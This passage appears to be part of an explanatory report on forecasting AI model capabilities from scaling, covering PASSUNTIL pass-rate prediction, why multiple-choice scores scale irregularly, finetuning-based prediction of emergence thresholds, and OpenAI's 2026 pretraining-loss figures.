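where *r* is the number of successes and *K* the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 gets a score of 0.005 per cent, where an ordinary test would almost certainly have given it zero.

The researchers trained two series of models and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each problem because pass rates improve at different speeds on easy and hard problems. For problems the small models hardly ever solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

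| Test | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the error of 0.05 per cent, but this was probably partly luck, because the same method was off by 3 per cent on the same test with the other series. The film test matters more because researchers often cite it as an example of an emergent ability. The small models made progress on it that ordinary scoring would have missed. A simpler method that fitted one curve to the whole test did better on the film test, with an error of 9 per cent.

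The predictions also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Because the researchers increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, the largest model took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the input, pass rates rose faster than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models' pass rates couldn't be measured properly. Hu and colleagues proved that having several steps in a task can't explain the faster rise if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the overall pass rate. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve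 based on two mechanisms fit the results better, but this is weak support because it had four adjustable numbers and the original had two. If they are right, measurements of small models could be accurate but describe a mechanism that larger models no longer use.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder

PASSUNTIL doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the rare correct answers that come from real ability can't be told apart from lucky guesses.

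In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe a further problem. They tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute. They first looked at the probability a model gave to the right answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions.

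They then calculated the right answer's share of the combined probability of the listed options. The proportion of questions on which this score closely followed compute fell to about 40 per cent. It fell further when they counted only whether the model chose the right option.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options change less regularly. Suppose that a small model gives the right option a probability of 1 per cent and the only wrong option 0.5 per cent, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 2 and 3 per cent. The right answer has become twice as probable, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now chooses the wrong one. The Brier score, a continuous measure, did not solve the problem because it also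 depends on the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for wrong answers, which would make these tests more predictable. But their results concern single questions, and averaging over a whole benchmark can partly cancel out irregular changes.

### Tuning small models to find a threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found another way to look ahead, which also works for multiple-choice tests. If researchers give a model extra training on a task, its scores begin to rise at an earlier stage of its general training. The more examples they use, the earlier the rise begins. The method uses this pattern to estimate when untuned models will start to improve:

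1. The researchers take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training. None can yet do the task. They tune each copy on various numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, *D*, they find the loss *E* at which scores start to rise. They treat the scores as flat until the loss falls to *E*, and as rising in a straight line after that.
3. They fit the curve $E(D) = k(\log D)^\alpha + C$, where *k*, α and *C* are constants, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

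They tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already improved suddenly. They used only a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion would start to improve, and each prediction was off by less than 0.1.

A difference of 0.1 in loss is a fairly generous margin, because it can mean a much larger model. In another experiment, the researchers used Llama 2 models to predict when scores would start to rise sharply on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. They estimated that this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody has trained the larger models on the same data to check this prediction.

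The table shows how far ahead each prediction method has worked. The last column converts the difference in compute into time, using the 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Prediction | Compute, compared with the largest model used to predict | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times | 6 years |
| Part of GPT-4's HumanEval score | at least 1,000 times | 4½ years |
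| Start of improvement on MMLU (tuning) | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| Start of improvement on school maths (tuning) | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| Start of improvement on grammar (tuning) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Start of improvement on common-sense questions (tuning) | 1.9 times | 5 months |
| Pass rates of a small model (PASSUNTIL) | about 2.6 times | 7 months |

OpenAI's predictions reach much further, but they are easier to make because they concern loss or problems that small models could already sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues started from models that scored no better than chance. A few months' warning could still help a company decide what to test before a release.

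Researchers can use Snell and colleagues' method only if they know which ability to look for and have examples to train on. The method would be harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a network, because that task combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that tuning may be less effective for such tasks. Chance differences between training runs could also shift the threshold, and their main predictions relied on a single run.

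Other methods use simpler tasks as early signs of a later ability. Abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict than others but still partly predictable, according to research that Berti and colleagues describe.

### The trend changed in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The company measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. At those losses, the models give the right token a chance of about 37, 40 and more than 45 per cent.

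The loss fell very unevenly. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected OpenAI to reach its late-2026 loss around 2031.

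Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. These laws describe the effect of scaling up a given method, and do not rule out a better method or a sudden increase in spending. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing research.

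The figure of seven makes the size of the change look more certain than it is. OpenAI says it has little test data, and Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so progress between 2023 and 2025 could look smaller than it was unless OpenAI corrected for this.

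Even if the figures are right, loss predicted ability poorly in those years. OpenAI's loss hardly moved, while the best time horizon on METR's tasks rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers improved models mostly through further training after the main run, especially training them to reason at length. The loss figures don't include the effect of this training. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability by April 2026, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

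Experts who follow AI closely were still making large forecasting errors in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic before they found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Forecasts have also been too high, as Naam showed by comparing METR's trend with real work inside OpenAI.

Extending a trend is therefore most reliable for the next model trained by the same method and judged by the same measure. OpenAI controlled both when it predicted GPT-4's loss. A forecaster looking several years ahead has to allow for new methods and for a measure that may stop tracking what people can do with the models.

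Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.
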